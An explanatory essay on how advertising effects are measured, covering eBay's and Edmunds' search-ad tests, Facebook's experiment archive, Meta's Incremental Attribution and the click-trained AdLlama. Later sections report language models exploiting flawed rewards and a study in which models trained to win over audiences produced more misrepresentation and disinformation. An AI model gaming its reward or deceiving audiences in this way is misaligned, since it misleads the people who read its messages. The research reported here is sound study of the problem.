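In 2008, the president of comScore, a company that sells data on internet use to publishers and advertisers, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that measuring the effect of an online ad on online sales was "straightforward". comScore compared the purchases of people who had seen an ad with those of people who hadn't, and reported improvements of as much as 300%. Lewis and Rao point out that if this were true, ads should have cost at least ten times what they did. In *The Offline Impact of Online Advertising* (2008), a comScore blog post about the article, the president cites 18 studies and their "consistently positive results". But if most ads go to likely buyers, comparisons of this kind will tend to come out positive whether or not the ads work.

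Lewis and Reiley (2009), in *Does Retail Advertising Work?*, point out that people who see an ad for the broker eTrade after searching for "online brokerage" are already looking for a broker. Differences in how much people are online can also make an ad look more effective than it is. Lewis and colleagues describe a one-day campaign on Yahoo!'s home page, after which searches for the brand appeared to double among people who had seen the ad. Searches rose almost as much in a control group that had seen an unrelated ad, because people who are online enough to see an ad on a given day also search more that day. The true effect was an increase of about 5%.

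Selection bias can also make an ad look worse than it is. In the Yahoo! retailer's experiment, people who later saw the ads had spent 16% less at the retailer in the two weeks before the campaign than people who did not see them. Heavy users of Yahoo! bought less from the retailer. Without the control group, an analyst would have concluded that the ads reduced sales. The apparent effect would have been highly statistically significant and three times as large as the real one. Advertisers therefore can't correct for selection bias by reducing every estimate by a standard amount.

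### What an optimizer learns from attributed sales

Many ad exchanges let advertisers pay for each attributed sale, and software then decides who sees the ads. A sale is closer than a click to what the advertiser wants, but paying per attributed sale also rewards targeting people who were going to buy anyway.

Suppose a shop can show its ad to 10,000 regular customers or to 10,000 strangers. Without the ad, 1,000 of the regulars and 10 of the strangers would buy something this week. The ad would add two sales among the regulars or 30 among the strangers. If every buyer clicks on the ad before buying, attribution credits it with 1,002 sales to regulars or 40 to strangers. An optimizer that earns a point for each attributed sale will learn to show the ad to the regulars. Its score will be about 25 times higher than if it had chosen the strangers, but the ad will cause only two sales instead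 of 30.

An optimizer can learn to target people who would have bought anyway, even if nobody intends this and it has no information about who those people are. It only has to try different audiences and keep the ones that score well. Retargeting is an obvious strategy for it to find, since people who have recently looked at a product are much more likely than others to buy it. The eBay test didn't examine how an algorithm learned, but its results show that attributed sales would have been a poor guide. Regular customers produced most of those sales, and the ads had almost no effect on those customers.

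Lewis and colleagues suggest building randomized experiments into the ad-delivery software, so that it continually withholds ads from some people and learns from the difference in sales. In the example, the software would then show the ad to the strangers. But these effects are so hard to measure that it would learn much more slowly than it does from attributed sales.

### Why the inflated figures lasted

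eBay was among the ten largest internet advertisers in the United States and had detailed records of every click and purchase. Blake and colleagues think such companies overspend mainly because they find it hard to measure what their ads cause, and the people who might have told them had little reason to. Search engines, publishers and the consultants who analyze campaigns all benefit when advertisers increase their budgets. Advertising made up 95% of Google's revenue in 2012. In March 2013, Google's help pages advised customers to calculate their return by taking the revenue from sales made through its ads, subtracting the cost of the ads and dividing by that cost. This treats every such sale as one that the ads caused. Inside the advertiser, a manager whose budget or bonus depends on good results has no more reason to question the figure.

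Competition may also keep companies buying ads on their own names. If a rival bids on a company's name, the company may feel it has to bid too. Both then pay the search engine, and both would save money if neither bid. Competitors did not start bidding on eBay's name when eBay stopped, though some retailers had already been bidding on phrases such as "ebay shoes" before the test and continued to do so.

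In a more recent dispute over sales figures, a former product manager at Meta, the owner of Facebook, filed a complaint with a London employment tribunal in August 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land. He alleges that Meta overstated the return on its Shops ads by 17% to 19% by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue, which it did not do for its other ads. According to the complaint, the Shops ads did no better than ordinary ones once those amounts were removed, and Meta had also subsidized their bids so that they appeared more often. Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'* reports that Meta rejected the allegations. In *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited and others* (2025), the tribunal dismissed the former manager's application for interim relief, a temporary remedy before a full hearing, but that decision doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. Even if they are,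 the error is far smaller than the one eBay found, and correcting it would still leave a figure calculated without a control group.

### Companies less famous than eBay

Almost everyone who shops online has heard of eBay, so its ads could introduce it to few new people. Blake and colleagues expect their results to apply to other well-known companies but perhaps not to small or new ones. *Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* reports an experiment on the review site Yelp that supports this distinction. Researchers gave three months of ads to more than 7,000 restaurants, chosen at random from about 18,000. The ads increased the restaurants' page views by 25% on average.

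People who search for a company's name have already heard of it, so brand keywords seem the least likely place for another company to get a different result from eBay's. In *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, Coviello, Gneezy and Götte repeated the brand-keyword test with Edmunds.com, an American website with information about cars. Edmunds had 700 employees and more than $200 million in annual revenue, and its site was among the 600 most popular in the country. In the autumn of 2015, the researchers switched off its brand ads in 105 of the country's 210 local markets, chosen at random.

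Traffic through free links rose, as it had at eBay, but by much less, and Edmunds lost more than half of the visits that had come through the ads. In markets where the ads had supplied an especially large share of its traffic, it lost about 72%. In VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, the researchers write that they don't know why the two companies' results differed so much, but they think the missing visitors probably went to competitors that had bid on the name "Edmunds". eBay saw no such response from its rivals, so the value of a brand ad may depend more on who would replace the company at the top of the page than on how well known the company is.

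However, the Edmunds test counted visits and did not measure revenue, so it can't show whether Edmunds earned back what it paid for its ads. eBay's non-brand ads had also brought in clicks that free links did not replace, and those clicks were worth very little, though a visit may be worth more to a site that provides information than to a shop.

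## Facebook's archive of advertising experiments

eBay learned what its search ads were worth by switching them off, which few advertisers are willing to do. Most have only the ordinary records of a campaign. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, tested how much such records can tell an advertiser. They took 663 Facebook experiments whose results they knew and tried to reproduce those results without the control groups. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, and they failed.

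In a later study, they instead used Facebook's experiments to train a model to predict a campaign's true effect from its summary figures, including its last-click sales. The model predicted the effects of other campaigns quite well, as long as those campaigns resembled the ones it was trained on.

The researchers are not independent of the company. Moakler works for Meta, which owns Facebook, and holds Meta stock. According to the funding note in *Close Enough?*, the other two became Facebook employees for three hours a week so they could use the data.

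### Experiments as an answer key

Facebook offers advertisers randomized experiments at no extra charge. It randomly splits the target audience into a test group and a control group, and enters the ad in auctions for both. When the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook instead shows the runner-up, which that person would have seen without the campaign.

Many people in the test group don't see the ad either. Some never open Facebook during the campaign, some don't scroll far enough, and for others the ad loses every auction. In the median experiment, 23% of the test group didn't see it. An advertiser that runs a campaign without an experiment can only compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't. The researchers therefore estimated each ad's effect from the test group alone, then checked the estimate against the experiment's result. LaLonde did something similar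 in 1986 for a job training program.

In the last draft before publication, Gordon and colleagues (2022) report that the experiments began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million people. Most measured several outcomes, so the 663 experiments gave 1,673 results. Marketers picture these outcomes as a funnel, with page views at the top, additions to a shopping cart in the middle and purchases at the bottom.

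For each user, the researchers knew such things as age, number of friends, interests, recent activity and earlier purchases from the advertiser. They also had Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. They doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms could get data this good.

### Two ways to correct for selection

If two people were equally likely to see an ad and only one of them did, comparing them is a little like running an experiment. Propensity-score matching is meant to find such people. A model estimates each person's probability of seeing the ad, called the propensity score. The researchers sorted these scores into 100 bands, each one percentage point wide. Within each band, they compared the purchase rates of people who had and hadn't seen the ad. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands where more people had seen it.

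Suppose a campaign has two bands of 100,000 people each. In one, people have a 30% chance of seeing the ad, and 1% would buy without it. In the other, they have an 80% chance of seeing it, and 4% would buy without it. In both bands, seeing the ad raises the purchase rate by 0.2 percentage points. Of the 110,000 people who see the ad, 3.4% buy, compared with 1.7% of the 90,000 who don't. That raw difference of 1.7 points is more than eight times the true effect, but comparing people within each band gives the correct 0.2 points.

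This works only if nothing missing from the records affects both who sees the ad and who buys. Suppose that in the 80% band, 4.1% of the people who saw the ad would have bought without it, compared with 3.6% of those who didn't see it. The estimated effect in that band is then 0.7 points instead of the true 0.2.

Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts how likely each person is to buy. The method then compares the two models' errors. If the first model gave a man a 30% chance of seeing the ad and he saw it, its error was 0.7. If the second gave him a 1% chance of buying and he bought, its error was 0.99. When people who saw the ad more often than predicted also tend to buy more often than predicted, the method attributes the extra purchases to the ad. The researchers used a more flexible version, which allows the ad to affect different people differently.

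Machine-learning models can memorize the data they learn from, which would distort the estimate. To prevent this, the researchers divided the users into three parts, trained the models on two and applied them to the third, then rotated the parts. They trained more than 10,000 models in all. But double machine learning, like matching, assumes that the records include everything that affects both seeing the ad and buying.

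### Estimates several times too high

The published paper reports these median lifts:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the funnel, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Bottom, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For outcomes at the bottom of the funnel, the median estimate from double machine learning was nearly five times the experimental one, and the median from matching was nearly thirteen times.

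The errors varied too widely for an advertiser to correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. In the 2022 draft, whose headline figures match the published ones, Gordon and colleagues report that double machine learning typically missed the experimental lift by 57 percentage points at the bottom of the funnel and by more than 100 points elsewhere. In one group of results where the experiments showed a bottom-of-funnel lift of about 4%, a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were below −62% and another quarter were above 41%.

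Noise in the experiments explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it. For three-quarters of the results, the double machine learning estimate differed from the experiment by a statistically significant amount. The method was usually more accurate than simply comparing people who had and hadn't seen the ad. It removed at least half of that comparison's error in more than half of cases, but increased the error in roughly a fifth.

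Both methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, as one would expect if the errors come from people who were going to buy anyway. Even for new customers, the typical error was large.

### Why 5,000 features were not enough

The outcome of Facebook's ad auction depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants. The prediction changes as Facebook learns more about the user, and the competing ads change from one auction to the next. To work out why someone saw an ad, a researcher would need to know which auctions the ad entered, what decided each one, and whether the ad then appeared on the screen.

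Most of the researchers' data described users at a single point in time. They recorded users' characteristics and interests on the Sunday before each campaign began. They had Facebook's prediction of how each user would respond, but only from the first time the auction considered that user for the ad.

Suppose a woman starts shopping for a tent in the second week of a camping store's campaign. Facebook's prediction for her rises, and the store's ad starts winning auctions. She sees the ad and buys a tent the next day. In the snapshot, she looks the same as a neighbor who has no plans to camp and never saw the ad. Both methods would compare the two and attribute the sale to the ad.

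Recording every auction would be expensive. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions a day, each with hundreds of relevant pieces of data, and they doubt that a company could justify the cost just to measure ads. They call their failure "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'"

There is some evidence for this diagnosis in a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built an ad-buying system that recorded its bids and accurately recovered the result of an experiment from them. Nobody has shown that this would work on a platform as complicated as Facebook. A better model for predicting who sees an ad would not necessarily help. If its predictions were perfect, everyone with a given set of features would either see the ad or miss it, leaving no similar people to compare.

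### Predicting the effect of a whole campaign

A platform with enough experiments may not need to know why each person saw an ad. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) treats each experiment as one example of how a campaign's ordinary figures relate to its true effect. This is a form of calibrating a proxy, which means using a sample of experiments to learn how a proxy metric relates to the true effect.

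The model predicts how many sales, or other outcomes, a campaign's ads caused per dollar spent. It uses information available before the campaign, such as the budget, industry and intended audience. It also uses the campaign's results: the share of people who saw the ad, the share of the test group who bought something, and the number of last-click sales. All of this information would be available even if the campaign had no control group. During training, the experiments supply the correct answers.

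The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts campaigns with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether last-click sales per dollar exceed some level. The data came from 998 experiments, which measured 2,226 outcomes in total. The paper counts each outcome as a separate experiment, so its headline figure of 2,226 overstates the number of independent campaigns.

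They tested the model on results left out of its training and scored it by R². A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the model did only as well as predicting the average effect for every campaign, and a negative score means it did worse. More expensive campaigns counted more toward the score.

The full model scored 0.88. Last-click sales over seven days, treated as the number of sales the ads caused, scored 0.19. With only information available in advance, the model scored 0.35. Adding the test group's purchase rate raised this to 0.46, and adding the seven-day last-click figure raised it to 0.85. Most of the improvement came from the kind of metric that had misled eBay.

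Two features of the test may make the model look better than it is. An experiment could contribute its page views to the training data and its purchases to the test, so some of the campaigns were not really new to the model. The researchers also used the same test group to calculate the predictors and the measured effect, so a chance increase in purchases could raise both. They think this matters little in such large experiments. The control groups were also much smaller than the test groups, typically 10% of users, so most of the noise in the measured effects came from the control groups, whose purchases were not used in the predictors.

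### Why a biased figure can still predict

On average, last-click sales per dollar were 1.33 times the sales per dollar that the ads caused. But campaigns with more last-click sales usually had larger true effects too. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Last-click sales can therefore still be useful to an advertiser who knows that they overstate the effect on average.

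The error varied by industry. Last-click figures were 1.2 times the true effect for online shops, 1.5 times for retailers and 2.0 times for travel companies. If two campaigns each have 30 last-click sales per $1,000, a good guess is that the ads caused 25 of them for an online shop but only 15 for a travel company. The model can learn corrections like these from the experiments without information about why they are needed.

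This also means that uncorrected last-click sales are an easy baseline to beat. They scored 0.90 for online shops, where they needed the least correction, but did worse than predicting the average for retailers and travel companies. An advertiser could probably get a good part of the improvement by dividing its last-click figure by the right number for its industry, although it would still need experiments to find that number.

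A biased figure stops being useful when the bias hides the effect. Suppose 5% of the people one campaign reaches would buy anyway, and the ad adds one percentage point. In another campaign, 4% would buy anyway and the ad adds two points. Both end with 6% buying, so the purchase rate cannot show which ad worked better. Gordon and colleagues simulated this problem. Their model scored 0.89 when campaigns with more purchases to begin with tended to have much larger effects, 0.44 when the two were unrelated, and 0.02 when those campaigns tended to have much smaller effects.

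eBay's search ads seem closer to the last case, since its regular customers accounted for most of the attributed sales and the ads had almost no effect on them. The researchers think last-click sales are more informative on Facebook because people go there to browse. Someone who stops scrolling, clicks on an ad and buys the product may well have had no plan to buy it, whereas someone who types a product's name into a search engine usually has a reason. They warn against assuming that the method would work as well for search ads.

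### New advertisers, industries and seasons

The model needed many experiments to learn from, scoring 0.37 with 50 results, 0.72 with 400, and 0.81 with 1,600. Every experiment in the data had at least a million people in its test group. A platform like Facebook can assemble such a collection, but hardly any single advertiser could.

The predictions were also less accurate for campaigns unlike those in the training data. The table's middle column gives the score when the model was trained on similar campaigns, and the last column gives the score when it was not.

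| Campaigns to predict | Similar campaigns in training | No similar campaigns in training |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers new to the model | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Online shops | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Retailers | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Campaigns from 2020, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The figure for new advertisers is probably the best guide to how well the method would work for a company that has never run an experiment. That figure is still far better than the 0.17 for last-click sales at the same companies. The figure for small advertisers is rough, because the researchers had only 55 results for them.

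The drop from 2019 to 2020 happened within a few months, since all of the experiments began between November 1, 2019 and March 1, 2020. The relation between a campaign's figures and its true effect changed noticeably in that time, perhaps because of the holiday shopping season. A model trained once and never updated could therefore become inaccurate quite quickly.

The proxy can also change. According to *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026*, a blog post by the vendor TheOptimizer, Meta stopped counting likes, shares, saves and comments as clicks when attributing sales in March 2026. After a change like that, a campaign with the same true effect would be credited with fewer last-click sales, and a model trained on the old figures would underestimate the campaign's effect.

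Gordon and colleagues recommend that a platform keep running small experiments in the background, without the advertisers' involvement, and add the results to the training data. This would also deal with another weakness of the archive, which contains only advertisers that chose to run experiments. Those advertisers may differ from the rest in ways that affect how well their ads work.

### Wrong decisions about campaigns

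An advertiser usually wants to know whether a campaign was good enough to repeat. Suppose a company makes $100 on each sale, so its ads must cause at least one sale per $100 spent to break even. If an experiment shows that a $100,000 campaign caused 500 sales, the company should stop. If the company relies instead on a model that estimates 2,000 sales from the same campaign, it will keep advertising and lose money.

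The researchers counted how often each method would lead to a different decision from the experiment, using a range of thresholds around the typical campaign's result. The model led to a different decision in 8% to 12% of cases, and last-click sales did so in 12% to 20%. For purchases and similar outcomes, with the threshold set at the median, the rates were about 12% for the model and 19% for last-click sales.

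The gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the jump in R² from 0.19 to 0.88 would suggest, because last-click sales can badly misstate the size of an effect and still fall on the right side of the threshold. Last-click sales rarely led to rejecting a good campaign but often led to approving a bad one, while the model made both mistakes about equally often. A company that mainly fears missing a good campaign would therefore gain little from the model. Some of the disagreements will also come from random error in the experiments, which can put a campaign on the wrong side of the threshold.

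### Meta's Incremental Attribution

Meta now lets advertisers use predictions of this kind to decide who sees their ads. Its Incremental Attribution setting, which became available worldwide in June 2025, directs a campaign toward sales that a model predicts the ad will cause. In AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, a Meta vice president says the company trained the system on data from thousands of past campaigns, so an advertiser doesn't have to withhold ads from anyone. Gordon and colleagues write that Meta developed its model independently, using methods similar to theirs. Amazon, where Gordon and Zettelmeyer now also hold positions, uses a version of their model to adjust its attribution.

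Predicting the effect of a finished campaign is easier than improving the next one. The shop in the eBay example could advertise to regular customers, who would produce 1,002 attributed sales, or to strangers, who would produce 40. If a model has learned that ads cause three-quarters of attributed sales, it will correct these figures to about 750 and 30. The optimizer will still choose the regular customers, although the ad causes only two sales among them and 30 among the strangers. To change that choice, the model has to predict that the ad will have less effect on regular customers, and a single correction for the whole campaign cannot do that.

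Even a model that makes such distinctions will have errors, and an optimizer tends to choose audiences for which the model predicts too many sales. If an ad would cause 10 sales per $1,000 in each of 100 possible audiences, and the model's predictions are unbiased but typically off by three sales, the highest prediction will be about 17 or 18. The optimizer will choose that audience, and the advertiser will get far fewer sales than it expects, which is the winner's curse again. The accuracy that Gordon and colleagues measured doesn't show how bad this problem would be, because their experiments predate Incremental Attribution and none of the campaigns had used the model's predictions to choose an audience.

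Testing whether the setting works requires comparing the true effects of campaigns with and without it. Most published figures come from companies with something to sell. Meta told AdExchanger that advertisers who tested the setting got 46% more incremental conversions on average than those who ran their campaigns as usual. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports an average improvement of 20% in earlier tests of the same kind of optimization.

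Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, compared Meta's Incremental Attribution setting with its standard setting in *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026). The comparison used returns measured in experiments, not those reported by Meta's own system. Between July 2024 and June 2025, campaigns using Incremental Attribution earned 0.80 times as much per dollar as those using the standard setting, with an 80% interval from 0.58 to 1.10. In the following year they earned 1.26 times as much, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.43.

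The evidence for what Haus calls a "notable reversal" is weaker than the phrase suggests. By a rough calculation, the more usual 95% intervals would be about 0.5 to 1.3 for the first year and 1.04 to 1.53 for the second, and the difference between the two years would not be statistically significant. More of the recent tests also came from brands that sell only directly to customers, for which the setting did best, at 1.38 times the standard return. For brands that also sell through other channels, the two settings were about equal, at 1.02. Some tests compared a brand's campaign with its own earlier results instead of running both settings at once.

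## Meta's language model trained on ad clicks

Meta also uses AI to write ads. When an advertiser types text into Meta's Ads Manager, a language model suggests other versions. In 2024 the company tested AdLlama, a model it had trained to write text that people click on. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than advertisers with an earlier model. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) measured neither purchases nor costs, but in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* they call the higher click-through rate a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. They explain in a footnote that purchases are the true goal, and that they "resort to" clicks because purchases are far noisier.

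### Learning from pairs of ads

The tool, called Text Generation, came out in November 2023. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore its suggestions. They can run up to five versions of an ad, and Meta's delivery software then shows the best-performing versions more often. For the first models behind the tool, Meta trained a small version of its Llama 2 model to imitate examples of rewritten ads. A larger model wrote some of these examples and, later, contractors wrote others. The examples contained no information about which ads had worked.

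Meta had that information in the records of an older feature, for which advertisers themselves wrote several versions of a text to run with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and made about seven million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. Facebook users' clicks replaced the judgments of the paid raters who usually compare a chatbot's responses.

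The researchers then trained a reward model to give each text a score, r. A standard formula turns two scores into the chance that text A gets the higher click-through rate:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual results of the pairs as likely as possible. On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

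This is not very accurate, but noise in the click data also limits how accurate any model could be. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. With 2,000 views each, they would get about 62 and 66 clicks, and chance typically moves each number up or down by about eight. The better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often seem wrong. These errors largely average out over millions of pairs.

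The pairs may be biased because Meta's software helped determine who saw each version, and bias does not average out. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) gives the example of a landscaping company with one ad about sustainability and another about beautiful gardens. The software may show the first to people who like the outdoors and the second to people who like home decor. The winner may then be the ad whose audience was more inclined to respond.

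*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measures such differences in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare versions of a campaign. Four of the five researchers work for Meta. The two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of comparisons, compared with only 0.16% in experiments with a no-ad control group. The differences shrank when the campaigns had the same settings, and the researchers found no sign of them in the 20 tests with the most closely matched settings. AdLlama's pairs also shared their settings, which should reduce the differences. But the pairs came from a different tool, and Jiang and colleagues don't report who saw each version.

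### The reward and its two penalties

AdLlama began as a copy of the newer imitation model. It read an advertiser's text, x, and wrote a new version, y. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to increase the average value of

reward(x, y) − β × drift − α × length(y)

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For a single text, it is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to write that text than the starting model is. Length is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

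Suppose one text has a reward of 2, is 60 tokens long, and is eight times as likely to come from AdLlama as from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and α is 0.005 (invented values), the penalties are 0.21 for the change in likelihood and 0.30 for length, which leaves 1.49. Another text has a reward of 2.1, but it is 100 tokens long and fifty times as likely to come from AdLlama as from the starting model. Its penalties are 0.39 and 0.50, which leaves 1.21, so training will favor the first text.

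The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts. The drift penalty is the usual way to keep a model from exploiting a faulty reward. Neither penalty adds information about sales.

Even with the penalties, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain amount of training, while the reward kept rising. The researchers therefore used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the model. But the second reward model had also learned from clicks, so it couldn't identify texts that attract people who click but never buy.

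### The ten-week trial

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen American advertisers and the newer imitation model to 17,632 others. Together the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers counted views and clicks on all their new ads in Facebook's mobile feed that aimed for an immediate response, whether or not the advertiser had used the AI's suggestions. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering advertisers one model instead of the other, but doesn't show how AdLlama compares with human writers working without AI.

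The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the older model. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). Based on the reported standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the relative increase is about 0.7% to 13%. A simpler comparison, using total clicks divided by total views, gave a 13% increase. AdLlama probably raised the click-through rate, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

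The interval is wide because views of the same advertiser's ads are not independent. Click-through rates can differ greatly between advertisers, such as a popular band and a furniture shop, so a few large advertisers can shift the average for a whole group. By a rough calculation from the standard errors in the paper, the roughly ten million views in each group provided only as much information as 70,000 independent views would.

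Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 each, compared with 16.8 for advertisers without it), although they created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. It also means that the delivery software had more versions of each ad to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more texts rather than better ones.

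### How many views a purchase needs

Lehr's rule shows why the researchers chose clicks. When each view either leads to an action or doesn't, the rule becomes

n = 16 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × d²)

where p is the usual rate of the action, d is the relative change and n is the number of views in each group. Suppose 1% of views lead to a click, and one in every 100 people who click makes a purchase. The purchase rate is then 0.01% of views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7% increase, an experiment needs

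- for clicks, 16 × 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 0.067²), or about 350,000 views per group
- for purchases, 16 × 0.9999 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.067²), or about 36 million views per group

Both figures would be higher if they accounted for similarities among views of the same advertiser's ads. At this purchase rate, ten million views per group would produce only about 1,000 purchases in each. Even if all the views were independent, the trial would have detected a 6.7% increase in purchases only about one time in three.

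Training data based on purchases would have been even less useful. A text with 2,000 views would lead to 0.2 purchases on average, so in about two-thirds of pairs with that many views per text, neither text would have led to a purchase. Clicks were a reasonable choice for training, but the researchers also used them to judge the result, which is a problem.

### From a click to a sale that the ad caused

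AdLlama improves an advertiser's return only if the extra clicks lead to extra profit. In 100,000 views, the older model's ads would get about 3,100 clicks and AdLlama's about 3,308. If 1% of people who click make a purchase, the older ads would bring in 31 sales. The 208 extra clicks would add about two more if those people are as likely to buy as the others, and none if they are only curious. Sales could even fall if the new text attracts different people. For example, an ad that leaves out a high price might get more clicks but fewer customers.

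There is some evidence that people who click on AI-written ads are no less likely to convert. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* describes a study commissioned by the advertising company Taboola, in which conversion rates remained stable when AI made the ads. But the AI ads got about as many clicks as the human ones, so the study doesn't show what happens to conversion rates when a company trains a model to get more clicks.

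Some of the people who click and buy would have bought anyway, as many of eBay's customers did. An ad can also cause sales without being clicked, as happened for the Yahoo! retailer. Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta's ordinary A/B tests don't show which ad caused more sales, even when they count purchases, because they compare the sales attributed to each ad.

The effect on ROI also depends on costs. Suppose an advertiser spends $400 and the ads cause 20 sales, each worth $25 in profit. The return is 25%. If AdLlama raises those sales by 6.7% at no extra cost, the return is about 33%. If it raises only clicks by 6.7%, the return stays at 25% if spending is unchanged, but falls to about 17% if the advertiser pays for each click. All of these returns are compatible with the trial's results.

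Meta could find out by running experiments with a no-ad control group for advertisers who use each model, then comparing the sales caused per dollar. It would need to combine many experiments because purchase data are so noisy. Burtch and colleagues examined 3,204 such experiments from about three months in 2025.

A company can also train a model on something closer to sales. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes search ads for Baidu, the Chinese search company. Its main reward is a prediction of how many views will lead to a conversion. In a live test, conversions per view rose by 9.19% compared with Baidu's old system. The researchers call this gain statistically significant but give no confidence interval. A model trained by imitation had already achieved a 5.25% gain.

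At first the researchers rewarded the model only for an ad's length and format. Adding predicted conversions to the reward raised the predicted conversion rate from 0.13% to 0.45%, but lowered a quality score, which covered accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising rules, from 0.88 to 0.66. The final system also rewarded these qualities and varied wording. Its quality score was 0.94, but its predicted conversion rate was only 0.20%, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain was lost. Some of that gain may never have been real, since the model could have been exploiting errors in the prediction.

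### Models that learned to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. The study had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. It instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

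A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between the messages as each character. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the first model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

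El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. In the table below, a win rate of 50% means that the audience liked both versions equally. They also used GPT-4o to flag misrepresentation in the sales messages and disinformation in the other two tasks, and the last two columns give the share of messages it flagged.

| Task | Model and training | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
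|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
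| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| News posts | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| News posts | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| News posts | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| News posts | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the paper's best-known figures combine results from different rows. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is Llama's gain in win rate, in percentage points, after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, but Llama's own rise was 26.2%. The figures for news posts come from the same row. With text feedback, Qwen gained 7.5 points and its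 disinformation rose by 188.6%.

The absolute changes were often small. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two checks the rate was the same before and after training. Qwen's result for news posts is much stronger, since flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024.

"Disinformation" here means any number that does not appear in the source. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78. This definition would also include a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and would exclude a false claim without a number. When Llama wrote news posts, disinformation fell with both training methods even though the posts became more popular.

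The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation in sales still increased in all four cases. But disinformation was unchanged on average in campaign statements and fell in three of four cases in news posts.

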